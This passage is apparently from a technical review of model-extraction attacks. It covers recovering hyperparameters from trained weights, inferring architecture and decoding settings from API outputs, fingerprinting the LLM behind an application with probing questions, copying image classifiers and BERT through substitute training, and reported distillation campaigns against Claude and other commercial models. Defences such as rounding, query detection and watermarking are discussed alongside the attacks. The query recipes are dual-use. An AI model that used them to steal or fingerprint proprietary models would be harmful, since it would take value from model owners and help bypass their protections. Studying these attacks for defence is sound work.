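Wang and Gong mainly use the attack to save on training fees. The service tunes λ on a small random sample of the customer's data, and the customer steals that value and pays for a single training run with it on the full dataset. Amazon and Microsoft both let customers supply their own λ.

They tested this on Amazon's service with a logistic regression, splitting the 45,210-record Bank dataset evenly between training and testing. The 3% sample was about 680 records. They extracted the resulting model's weights with 200 prediction queries, which cost $0.02 in total. The table compares the result with tuning on all the training data and with doing everything on a sample. The last column gives the difference in test accuracy as a share of the accuracy from full tuning.

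| Method | Data for tuning λ | Data for the final model | Cost | Relative accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 100% | 100% | $1.02 | – |
| Sample only | 15% | 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Train, steal, retrain | 3% | 100% | $0.16 | 0.92% |

If full tuning gave a model that was 90% accurate, an error of 0.92% would be a difference of about 0.8 percentage points. Stealing λ did better than using a sample alone because an unrepresentative sample could affect only λ, and small changes in λ change the final model little. In the sample-only method, an unrepresentative sample also affected the weights.

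In simulations, the strategy needed about an eighth of the computation of full tuning for ridge regression on the dataset with 529 features, using a 3% sample, and about a fifteenth for a support vector machine on the Bank data, using a 1% sample. In both cases, the final model performed almost exactly as well as a fully tuned one. The reduction was greater for larger datasets because the computation needed for tuning grows faster than the amount of data.

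The Amazon test is better evidence about cost than about secrecy. The value of λ came from SigOpt, an outside tuning service that worked with Amazon's platform, and Wang and Gong report the accuracy of the final model but not how close the stolen λ was to the true one. A customer with so little data could also more simply have tuned λ on the 680 records using their own computer. Wang and Gong ran their own experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

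The paper acknowledges that the strategy is worthwhile only if a small sample is enough to find a good λ but not to train a good model, and the customer lacks the computing power or expertise to do the tuning. Customers without the expertise could hardly carry out the attack themselves, though the paper suggests that someone could sell it to them as a service.

### Rounding the weights

The second theorem suggests a defence. If error in the weights causes error in the estimate of λ, a service can round the weights before releasing them. Rounding to one decimal place changed the accuracy or squared error of every model by less than 2%.

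How much protection rounding gives depends on the penalty. On the Diabetes dataset, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error in λ by about 10¹¹ for ridge regression, which has an L2 penalty, but only by about 100 for LASSO, the same regression with an L1 penalty. Part of that gap arises because the error for ridge regression was close to zero before rounding. But LASSO remained exposed after rounding, with the attack's estimates still within about 0.1% of the true λ on all three regression datasets.

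The reason is that the attack divides by aᵀa, so its estimate is more sensitive to errors when aᵀa is small. With an L2 penalty, a is proportional to the weights, which are often small, whereas with an L1 penalty it contains only their signs. For ten weights of 0.05 each, the sum of the squared weights is 0.025, while the sum of the squared signs is 10, or 400 times as much. Wang and Gong conclude that L2 penalties are the safer choice for a service that rounds.

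The effect of rounding also depends on the loss function. On the Madelon dataset, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error by about 10⁵ for logistic regression with an L2 penalty and by about 10⁶ for a support vector machine with a squared loss, but only by about 100 for a standard support vector machine.

Rounding made the money-saving strategy less profitable but did not stop it. With weights rounded to one decimal, a 10% sample of the Bank data still produced a support vector machine whose accuracy was within about 0.1% of that from full tuning, using a sixth of the computation. The one-weight example suggests why a poor estimate can still be useful. The estimate is off by 12%, but training on the same data with λ = 0.88 gives a weight of 1.70, compared with 1.67 for the true λ.

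Rounding the weights that customers download also does nothing to prevent equation solving if the service still calculates its scores from the unrounded weights. The service would have to round the scores as well. The paper mentions adding noise to the objective during training as another possible defence, but does not test it.

### How restrictive the assumptions are

The assumptions are reasonable for a customer attacking a 2018-style training service, because the customer supplied the data and Amazon and Microsoft made their algorithms public. They are hard for anyone else to meet. A competitor who copies a logistic regression spam filter through its API can get the weights, but cannot calculate b without the emails the filter was trained on.

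The attack also fails if the algorithm is unknown. In some cases no attack could succeed, because a logistic regression with one value of λ and a support vector machine with another might end up with identical weights, and nobody could tell from the weights which algorithm produced them. The attack recovers only settings that multiply a penalty in the objective, which excludes the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples each step uses) and the number of trees in a random forest.

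The remaining assumption is that training ended at or near a minimum. This usually holds for linear models, whose objectives tend to have a single minimum that standard software can find, but it often fails for large neural networks.

### Networks that do not stop at a minimum

*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the size of the gradient over the full training data. The gradient shrank during successful training of a small image classifier and of BERT, an early language model. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, although both models kept improving. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) reports that the gradient of a 120-million-parameter language model more than doubled near the end of training. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports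 a similar doubling with a newer training method when weight decay was high. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and in the simplest training algorithm it has the same effect as an L2 penalty.

Normalisation layers, which most large networks contain, cause a more basic problem. They rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size, so doubling all the weights in the layer just before one leaves the network's output unchanged. The loss therefore has no slope in the direction of those weights, so its gradient b is perpendicular to them. The gradient of an L2 penalty, a, points along the weights, so aᵀb = 0 and the attack returns λ = 0 whatever the true value was. The attack also has no minimum to use, because two perpendicular vectors can add up to zero only if both are zero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) similarly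 concludes that, with weight decay, many networks have only "trivial" points of zero gradient, where the objective curves too sharply for training to settle at practical step sizes.

Weight decay leaves a different trace in these layers. As Defazio shows, it drives the ratio between the length of the gradient and the length of the weights towards

‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/γ)

where g is the gradient on one batch of examples and γ is the learning rate. Training an image classifier with λ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.1 should give a ratio of about 0.045, and in Defazio's experiment the layers quickly settled near the predicted value. In principle, an attacker could turn this around and solve for λ. But that would take the training data, the batch size and the learning rate, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the ratio lag behind the formula. Defazio's purpose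 was to make training more stable, and the paper does not propose an attack.

Language models raise another difficulty because developers often train them with AdamW, which does not minimise the loss plus an L2 penalty. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when every step uses the full training data, its solution solves the problem of minimising the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. This means λ can be at most 1 divided by the largest absolute weight, or 0.5 if that value is 2. But any weight strictly inside the limits has a loss gradient of zero, so its equation contains no information about λ.

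So the zero-gradient attack does not generally work on large networks. It may work on a small network that has no normalisation layers and was trained close to a minimum, like Wang and Gong's networks.

### Later attacks on training settings

Later researchers have recovered training settings without assuming that training reached a minimum, mostly by training many models with known settings and comparing them with the target. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, then trained further networks to identify those settings from the weights. These networks identified the optimiser (training algorithm) and the method of weight initialisation fairly accurately, but were poor at identifying the batch size. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical model, revealed a good deal about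 the settings. The attack needs the target's weights but not its training data.

Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, inferred a model's training settings from its scores instead. They wanted to find out whether particular records had been in the training data, and this kind of attack works best when the attacker's own models use the same settings as the target. For each candidate combination of learning rate and batch size, they trained models on similar data, compared the distribution of these models' losses with the target's, and kept the combination that matched best. Its learning rate was close to the true one, and the attack worked almost as well with this combination as with the true settings.

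The method needs about 1,000 models for an attack that would otherwise take 256. The attacker also needs data from the same source as the target's, and in the experiments the two datasets partly overlapped. Pradhan and colleagues mostly tested image classifiers that they made by adjusting only a small part of existing networks. Training 1,000 large models from scratch would take far more compute.

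*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) infers a model's hyperparameters without querying the model. It uses a single published plot, such as a graph of the model's loss during training, after learning from plots of other models. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, show that a compromised software component can record the settings during training and later leak them through the finished model. They estimate that finding a competitive set of training settings for a language model with 7 billion parameters can take up to 20 days of GPU time.

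## Inferring architecture and settings from patterns in the outputs, 2018 to 2026

Eilertsen and colleagues needed a target's weights to identify its settings. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2018, had already described a similar method that used only the target's outputs. The method treats the problem as ordinary classification, in which each example is a whole neural network and the labels are its settings.

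### A classifier of classifiers

The researchers used networks that recognise handwritten digits, because each takes only about five minutes to train. All the networks have convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by fully connected layers. The researchers varied 12 attributes. Eight describe the architecture, including the number of layers of each type and whether the network uses max-pooling (shrinking the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block). The other four are the training algorithm, the batch size, how much of the data was used, and which portion.

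They trained 10,000 random combinations in 40 GPU-days, discarded networks with less than 98% accuracy, and added ensembles of networks that differed only in their random seed. They used 5,000 of the resulting 11,282 classifiers to train the attack and 1,000 others as its targets.

The attack, called kennen, has three variants:

- **Fixed queries (kennen-o).** The attacker sends the same 100 ordinary digit images to every network. Each answer has ten probabilities, so each network yields a list of 1,000 numbers. A second network, the metamodel, learns to predict all 12 attributes from such lists.
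- **One crafted query (kennen-i).** The attacker adjusts the pixels of a single image until, for example, networks with max-pooling tend to classify it as a 1 and networks without it as a 0. The target's label for this image is then the prediction. Each attribute needs its own image.
- **Both (kennen-io).** The attacker optimises 100 images and the metamodel together.

Crafting images requires gradients, but only from the attacker's own networks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 12 attributes, and for max-pooling alone.

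| Method | Answer used | Average | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Fixed queries | All probabilities | 73.4% | 94.9% |
| Fixed queries | Ranking of the digits | 69.7% | 90.8% |
| Fixed queries | Least likely digit | 54.4% | 73.6% |
| Fixed queries | Label only | 39.5% | 58.8% |
| One crafted query | Label only | 52.7% | 94.8% |
| Both | All probabilities | 80.1% | 99.5% |

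Replacing the probabilities with a ranking reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly, but returning only labels left accuracy less than five points above chance. Accurate digit classifiers nearly all give the same label to an ordinary image, so an attacker learns little from the label about how they differ. The classifiers vary more in which digit they rank least likely, though an API is unlikely to return only that. Crafted images can make the classifiers give different labels, but these images look unnatural, so a provider could spot them more easily.

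Some attributes were much harder to predict than others. With fixed queries and full probabilities, the metamodel identified the training algorithm 71.8% of the time and the batch size 50.4% of the time, where chance was 33.3% for both. Wang and Gong's attack cannot recover either setting. The metamodel's errors mostly fell on neighbouring values. For example, it confused two layers with three more often than with four, which suggests that it had learned something about depth and not just memorised quirks of particular networks.

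### Targets unlike the training set

In these tests, the targets came from the same pool as the networks used to train the attack. The researchers also tried harder splits. In one, they trained the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on targets with four, and the combined method kept 81% of its advantage over chance. It kept 70% when the targets used both a training algorithm and a batch size missing from the training set.

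These figures exclude the attributes on which the two groups differed. A metamodel trained only on networks with two or three layers cannot output "four", so an attacker using it to find the depth would have got a wrong answer every time.

For a more realistic test, the researchers took 19 ready-made ImageNet classifiers from five architecture families. The attack had to identify the family of a network it had not seen. With fixed queries, it was right 90.4% of the time after 100 queries and 94.8% after 1,000, against 20% by chance. Knowing the family helped a little with a second attack, which alters images slightly to fool the target. The target's error rate was 85.7% when the alterations were designed for the predicted family and 82.2% when they were designed for a mixture of families. The test used few networks. It shows that the attack can recognise a new variant of a familiar design,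 but there was no correct label for a network from outside the five families.

*DREAM* (2023) criticises another assumption, that an attacker can train kennen's reference models on the same data as the target. Outsiders rarely have that data, so *DREAM* looks for patterns in the outputs that persist when the reference models come from a different domain. The later version, *DREAM* (2024), still relies on some overlap between the reference models and the target, so that their outputs carry similar information.

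### Temperature and other decoding settings

Training thousands of language models for comparison would be far too expensive, but some of a language model's settings apply only after training. Once the softmax has given every token a probability, a decoding algorithm picks one. Greedy search takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several possible continuations and returns the one that is most likely as a whole. Sampling draws a token at random, usually with adjustments:

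- A temperature τ divides every logit, so a value below 1 favours the likelier tokens.
- Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens. (This is separate from top-k logprobs, which only affect what the API reports.)
- Top-p or nucleus sampling allows the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) considered companies that build writing tools on someone else's model. Such a company may pay people to judge the text that different settings produce. They estimated that comparing nine configurations this way could cost $63,000.

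The attack compares the probabilities before and after decoding. The attacker gets the first set from the underlying model, either through its API or from an open copy, and estimates the second by sending the tool one prompt thousands of times and counting the tokens. If p₁ and p₂ are two tokens' probabilities before decoding, and p₁′ and p₂′ are their probabilities after it, then

τ = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(p₁′/p₂′)

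In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top two tokens have probabilities of 66.5% and 24.5%, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1. If those tokens make up 86.7% and 11.7% of the tool's answers, the logarithm of the ratio is 2, so the temperature is 1/2, or 0.5.

Top-k and top-p sampling do not affect this calculation. They remove the unlikely tokens and scale up the rest by a common factor, which cancels in the ratio. The factor can also be used to estimate p. If the temperature is 1 and p is 0.8, the top two tokens are kept, and the first one's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.731. Dividing the old value by the new one gives 0.91, the total original probability of the kept tokens. This is higher than 0.8 because adding the second token takes the total past the limit. The excess is usually much smaller with a real vocabulary, and on GPT-3 the attack estimated a true p of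 0.8 as 0.801.

The attacker can infer the other settings without a formula. Under plain top-k sampling, k is the number of different tokens that ever appear, and it is the same for every prompt. If repeated requests always return the same text, the tool is using greedy or beam search. The attacker can tell these apart by asking for one more token at a time, because only beam search revises earlier words. In the paper's example, students "opened their doors to the public", but when the output was one token longer, "to the public" changed to "for the first time".

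In one test, the attack identified the right combination of methods for all 100 simulated services. Estimating the temperature took about 10,000 queries. The most complicated case took about 400,000 short queries, which would have cost $0.80 on the smallest version of GPT-3 and $40 on the largest. As a defence, the researchers replaced a tenth of the tokens with other likely ones. This made the attack estimate a temperature of 0.8 as 0.92, but it also made the text slightly worse. An attacker who knew the replacement rate might be able to correct the estimate.

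The researchers attacked only services they had set up themselves. The temperature and top-p formulas also need a reference model that closely matches the target, which is a problem if the company has fine-tuned its model on private data. In concurrent work, *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues recovered top-k and top-p settings and concluded that hiding such details behind an API seems infeasible.

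### Naming the model behind an application

An attacker may first need to find out which model an application uses. Asking the model is unreliable because some models misidentify themselves (SOLAR, an open model, gives its name as GPT-3) and a developer can instruct any model to give a false name. But even a wrong answer can help identify a model that gives it consistently. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) identify models by sending eight questions and passing the replies to a trained classifier. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers similarly across applications. "Who created you?" worked well, as did harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently.

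Their method resembles kennen, but the classifier predicts the model's name. They simulated applications built on 42 model versions, varying the developer's instructions, the sampling settings and the surrounding software, and tested on configurations that were not in the training data. The classifier identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. It was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

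An attacker who learns the name of the open model behind an application can download its weights and read off the full architecture, which is more than kennen could infer. The name of a proprietary model does not reveal its architecture.

A second version of LLMmap can handle new models without retraining, by matching replies against a database of signatures. Its accuracy was 81% for models that were in the database but not in the training data. Someone must therefore have queried the model under its real name first. (Other researchers have built signatures from logits, which depend on linear algebra instead of writing style.)

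An application can resist by replacing any reply that contains a refusal or a model's name. This cut the attack's accuracy by more than half, but the accuracy recovered when the researchers switched to other kinds of question. A complete defence is hard to imagine because, as *AdaptPrint* (2026) notes, these fingerprints come from a model's intrinsic characteristics, unlike watermarks, which developers add on purpose. The observer may not need to choose the questions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a classifier that told the text of five vendors' models apart with 97% accuracy. It also describes a method that identified which of 14 models was controlling a web-browsing agent from the actions and timings that a website recorded.

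### Speed, caches and hardware

Larger models generally take longer to produce each token and cost more to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used serving speeds and prices to estimate that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but cautioned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of 2. Outsiders making such estimates have to guess the provider's hardware and profit margin. Response times also depend on queues, how the provider groups requests, and network delay, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out.

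*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic attack. It measures the time to the first token, which grows with the model's depth and width and the prompt's length, because the model spends that time mostly on passing the prompt through its layers. The attack estimates the width separately by applying linear algebra to logprobs, then works out the depth and the number of parameters. For open models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 53% on average. The timing part takes only 10 million tokens, but the whole attack takes more than 200 billion for models with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

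Some attacks infer a model's architecture from response times or hardware measurements instead of its answers. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's embedding model responded faster to cached prompts, in a way that suggested it was a decoder-only Transformer. In that design, a token's internal state depends only on the tokens before it, so a service can reuse its work when prompts share an opening. Attackers with access to the hardware can learn more. Oliynyk and colleagues review attacks that infer a network's architecture from power use, electromagnetic emissions or memory access. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes power traces in which convolutional layers appear as repeating peaks and ReLU activations as sharp spikes, so an attacker can sometimes count the layers. A customer of a cloud API normally cannot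 take these hardware measurements.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave benchmark scores for models of eight sizes, but the company did not say which sizes it sold through its API as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, ran the API models on the same benchmarks and looked for the closest match to the paper's scores. The table shows the results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage.

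| API model | Score | Closest GPT-3 model | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350 million parameters | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 54.7% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175 billion | 78.9% |

Gao called this suggestive but not "ironclad", since OpenAI was probably still fine-tuning the models. The match was convincing because the reference models came from the same family and differed mainly in size. Newer proprietary models have no such published series. Comparing them with other companies' models on ordinary benchmarks would be misleading because small models have improved so much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months.

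Li uses obscure facts instead, such as the year in which a little-known institution was founded. A model cannot work these out by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li put 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty to 93 open models of known size and fitted a line:

accuracy = α · log₁₀(parameters) + β

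Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Solving the equation for the number of parameters gives an estimate of a proprietary model's size from its score, with a 90% interval of about 3.2 times in either direction. A model that loses 8 points by declining to answer looks about three times smaller. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not smaller models.

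Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a model's size from how well it remembers famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 37 works, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, in 123,000 prompts and measured how often it predicted the next word. Nikolić then fitted a curve to the results from 19 open models. When refitted without each model in turn, the curve predicted the missing model's size to within a factor of 2.

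All 19 were dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the curve usually underestimates their total size. Nikolić therefore reports lower bounds for proprietary models. For all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, the bound was below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it.

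The two methods give very different estimates for GPT-4.1. Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters, with an interval from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion, with a lower bound of 111 billion. A lower bound is compatible with a higher estimate, but the known bias in Nikolić's method doesn't fully explain the gap. Its worst underestimate among the open mixtures of experts was by a factor of about 5. Correcting for an error that large would put GPT-4.1 at around 620 billion, still just below Li's interval. The methods also rank models differently by size. Nikolić's curve puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about seven times the size of GPT-4.1, whereas Li's estimates put it below GPT-4.1.

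Factors other than size could distort either method's estimates. Refusals lower Li's estimates, and training a model not to recite books would lower Nikolić's. Both methods also assume that size and knowledge are related in a proprietary model as they are in the open models used for calibration, and the proprietary model's API offers no way to check this. Asking more questions reduces the random error in a score but not the error from an unsuitable comparison. No query can confirm an estimate of GPT-4.1's parameter count, whereas an attacker who has solved for the weights of a logistic regression can test them with one more query.

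## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers, 2017 to 2026

An attacker who only wants a model's predictions does not need its size, settings or weights, and can train a substitute on its answers to chosen inputs. Tramèr and colleagues resorted to this in 2016 when they had only labels, but their targets were small. Later researchers copied deep networks this way, and by 2026 American companies were accusing Chinese competitors of doing the same to commercial language models.

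The training step is the same as in distillation, the standard technique of training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger model. Developers who distil their own model also have its logits, its training data and the true labels, whereas an attacker has only what the API returns. Much of the research is therefore about which inputs to send.

### Rough copies that fool the original

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried to make image classifiers fail by altering images slightly. The usual methods need the classifier's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the scores, but an API does not provide it. So they trained a substitute model on the target's answers, used the substitute's gradient to alter the images, and sent them to the target.

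They allowed themselves only labels and a small set of starting images. Random noise did not work as queries, so they made new images from old ones:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x)

Here y is the label the target gave to image x, F_y is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is a step size. Each pixel's value changes by λ in the direction that raises the score. The attacker has the target label the new images, retrains the substitute on the whole collection, and repeats. The collection doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. If the attacker makes new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

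The main target was a digit classifier, about 95% accurate, that the online service MetaMind had trained on 50,000 images uploaded by the researchers. A substitute that started from 150 standard test images reached 81% accuracy, and one that started from 100 digits drawn with a laptop trackpad reached 67%. The researchers then altered 10,000 images to fool each substitute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified up to 84% of the images made with the first substitute and 79% of those made with the second. The alterations shifted pixels by up to 30% of their range, but people could still read the digits. Models on Amazon's and Google's services misclassified 96% and 89% of images altered using logistic-regression substitutes trained with 800 queries.

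A mediocre copy can be good enough to make inputs that fool the target model. In a test on traffic signs, inputs made with a substitute that was 60% accurate fooled the target at least roughly as often as those made with substitutes that were 71% accurate. Attacks using substitutes also worked against defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a model's gradients around its training examples. The method blocked attacks computed on the target itself, but the substitute still had usable gradients.

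### Copying image classifiers with unrelated photographs

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tried to make a copy that did the target model's job well, without knowing the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes meant. They sent the target 60,000 random ImageNet photographs and trained a network to reproduce the probabilities it returned. In another version, a program learned which categories of photograph to send, favouring those on which the target was confident, the target's answers were varied, and the copy still disagreed with the target.

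| Target recognises | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy, random photos | Copy, chosen photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

In the last row, the copy recovered 82% of the target's accuracy even though ImageNet has no category for diabetic eye disease. A disease grade for a photograph of a dog is meaningless, but it presumably still depends on the colours and textures that the target uses to grade retinas. Choosing the photographs made this copy worse than picking them at random, because the target was confident about every image and so its confidence didn't help the program learn which ones to choose. Choosing helped much more when the pool included the target's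 own training images. For birds, 10,000 chosen queries from that pool did as well as 60,000 random ones.

In the 2019 conference version, Orekondy and colleagues add that the approach of Tramèr and colleagues did no better than chance on these targets. Their own attack was helped by the fact that both the targets and the copies started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the attack using the same ImageNet queries, points out that it also assumes an API that returns complete probabilities. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that the copy could have a different architecture from the target if both had been pretrained.

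The researchers also copied a commercial service that identifies facial characteristics. They spent $30 on queries and produced a copy with 76% to 82% of the service's performance on two sets of faces. They had no access to the service's test data, so they made their own test sets from the service's answers and checked those answers by hand.

Some later attacks generate their own images instead of using public ones. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that these attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard test, as in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

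### Copying BERT with nonsense

Pretraining matters even more for text. Google released BERT publicly, and many developers built products by adding a small layer to it and training the result on their own examples (fine-tuning). An attacker can also download BERT and fine-tune it on the product's answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that this works without any real examples of the task.

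They sent either random words or text from Wikipedia. For tasks with two inputs, they added simple rules, such as building each question from words in its passage. One resulting question was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" Most of the costs in the table are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia |
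|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | – | 66.8% |

The scores for finding answers are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct words on a scale from 0 to 100. The yes-or-no copy was poor, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Training it on random words failed altogether. With 50 times as many Wikipedia queries, at a cost of $516, the yes-or-no copy reached 72.7%.

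The copy learned something from the nonsense questions that people could not see in them. The researchers trained five versions of the passage model and picked out nonsense questions on which all five gave the same answer. Three people who tried these questions matched the models' answer less than a quarter of the time, compared with 77% for real questions. Training on these questions also produced better copies than training on ones on which the models disagreed.

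The copy's knowledge of language came mostly from its own pretraining. A small network without pretraining scored about 80 when trained on real questions with the target's answers, but only 59 with Wikipedia queries. Starting from XLNet, a stronger model than BERT, raised the copy's score from 86.1 to 89.2. So the attacker needs the target's answers only to train the copy on the task, and a better starting model produces a better copy.

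### How much the probabilities help

A substitute usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy

−Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

where pₖ is the target's probability for class k and qₖ is the copy's. The slope of this loss with respect to the copy's logit for class k is qₖ − pₖ, and training moves each logit in the opposite direction. Suppose the target gives the probabilities from the earlier example, and the copy is already too confident in class A:

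| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Copy's probabilities | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Slope, learning from probabilities | 0.135 | −0.095 | −0.040 |
| Slope, learning from the label A | −0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |

Training on the target's probabilities lowers the copy's logit for A and raises the others, bringing the copy closer to the target. A label alone is treated as a probability of 1 for A, so training on it raises the logit for A further and moves the copy away from the target on this input. The copy can still learn the target's uncertainty, but only from the labels of many similar inputs.

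For the 256-class object classifier, Orekondy and colleagues found that copies trained on labels alone were 76% to 84% as accurate as copies trained on all the probabilities. Copies trained on the top two probabilities were 91% as accurate, and those trained on the top five were 96% as accurate. Rounding every probability to two decimals reduced accuracy by only 1%.

The difference was much smaller in the BERT experiments. Using labels alone lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for sentiment, 0.7 for comparing sentences and 0.8 for yes-or-no questions. These tasks have only two or three classes, so there is less to learn from the probabilities of the other classes, and one class often had nearly all the probability. Krishna and colleagues conclude that hiding the probabilities is not a viable defence. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copying from labels can also survive adding noise to the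 probabilities.

### Detecting the queries

A provider can also look for suspicious queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues designed *PRADA* (2018) to examine the distances between a customer's queries. The distances between ordinary inputs tend to follow a bell curve, while those between artificial inputs, such as the altered images that Papernot and colleagues sent, do not. The detector caught all the extraction attacks known at the time without a false alarm, but that result did not carry over to later attacks. *D-ADD* describes it as unsuited to detecting copying in the style of Knockoff Nets, and attackers who know about a detector can often evade it.

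As one of their defences, Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to spot nonsense queries. It separated those based on Wikipedia from real queries about 99% of the time. But it would be of little use for tasks where attackers can easily collect real queries, and an attacker might find nonsense that it accepts. Providers also have to be careful about rejecting strange inputs, because honest customers send them too.

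In their other defence, watermarking, the provider deliberately gives wrong answers to 0.1% of queries and records both the queries and the answers. A copy tends to memorise these answers, so the provider can later recognise it. On the sentence-comparison task, a copy reproduced 53% of the wrong answers after three passes through the data and 87% after ten, compared with 3% for a copy made without watermarking. Watermarking can prove a theft after it has happened but can't prevent it, and it works only if the thief lets others query the copy. A thief who expects a watermark can also try to remove it.

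### Distillation of commercial language models

A competitor can train its own model on a language model's answers without seeing any logprobs. Each token in an answer serves as a training label for the text before it, so a 500-token answer supplies 500 labels. Limits on logprobs, which providers tightened after the 2024 attacks, therefore do little to prevent this kind of copying.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, so the campaigns were easier to detect by comparing accounts than by examining one. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and software tool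 use. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The same month, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Yang Liang (2026) reports for the Chinese site DoNews that Google shares the concern that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities faster and more cheaply.

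In September, Anthropic expanded its allegations to seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, about nine times the February total, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a joint advisory on distillation that month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

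DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

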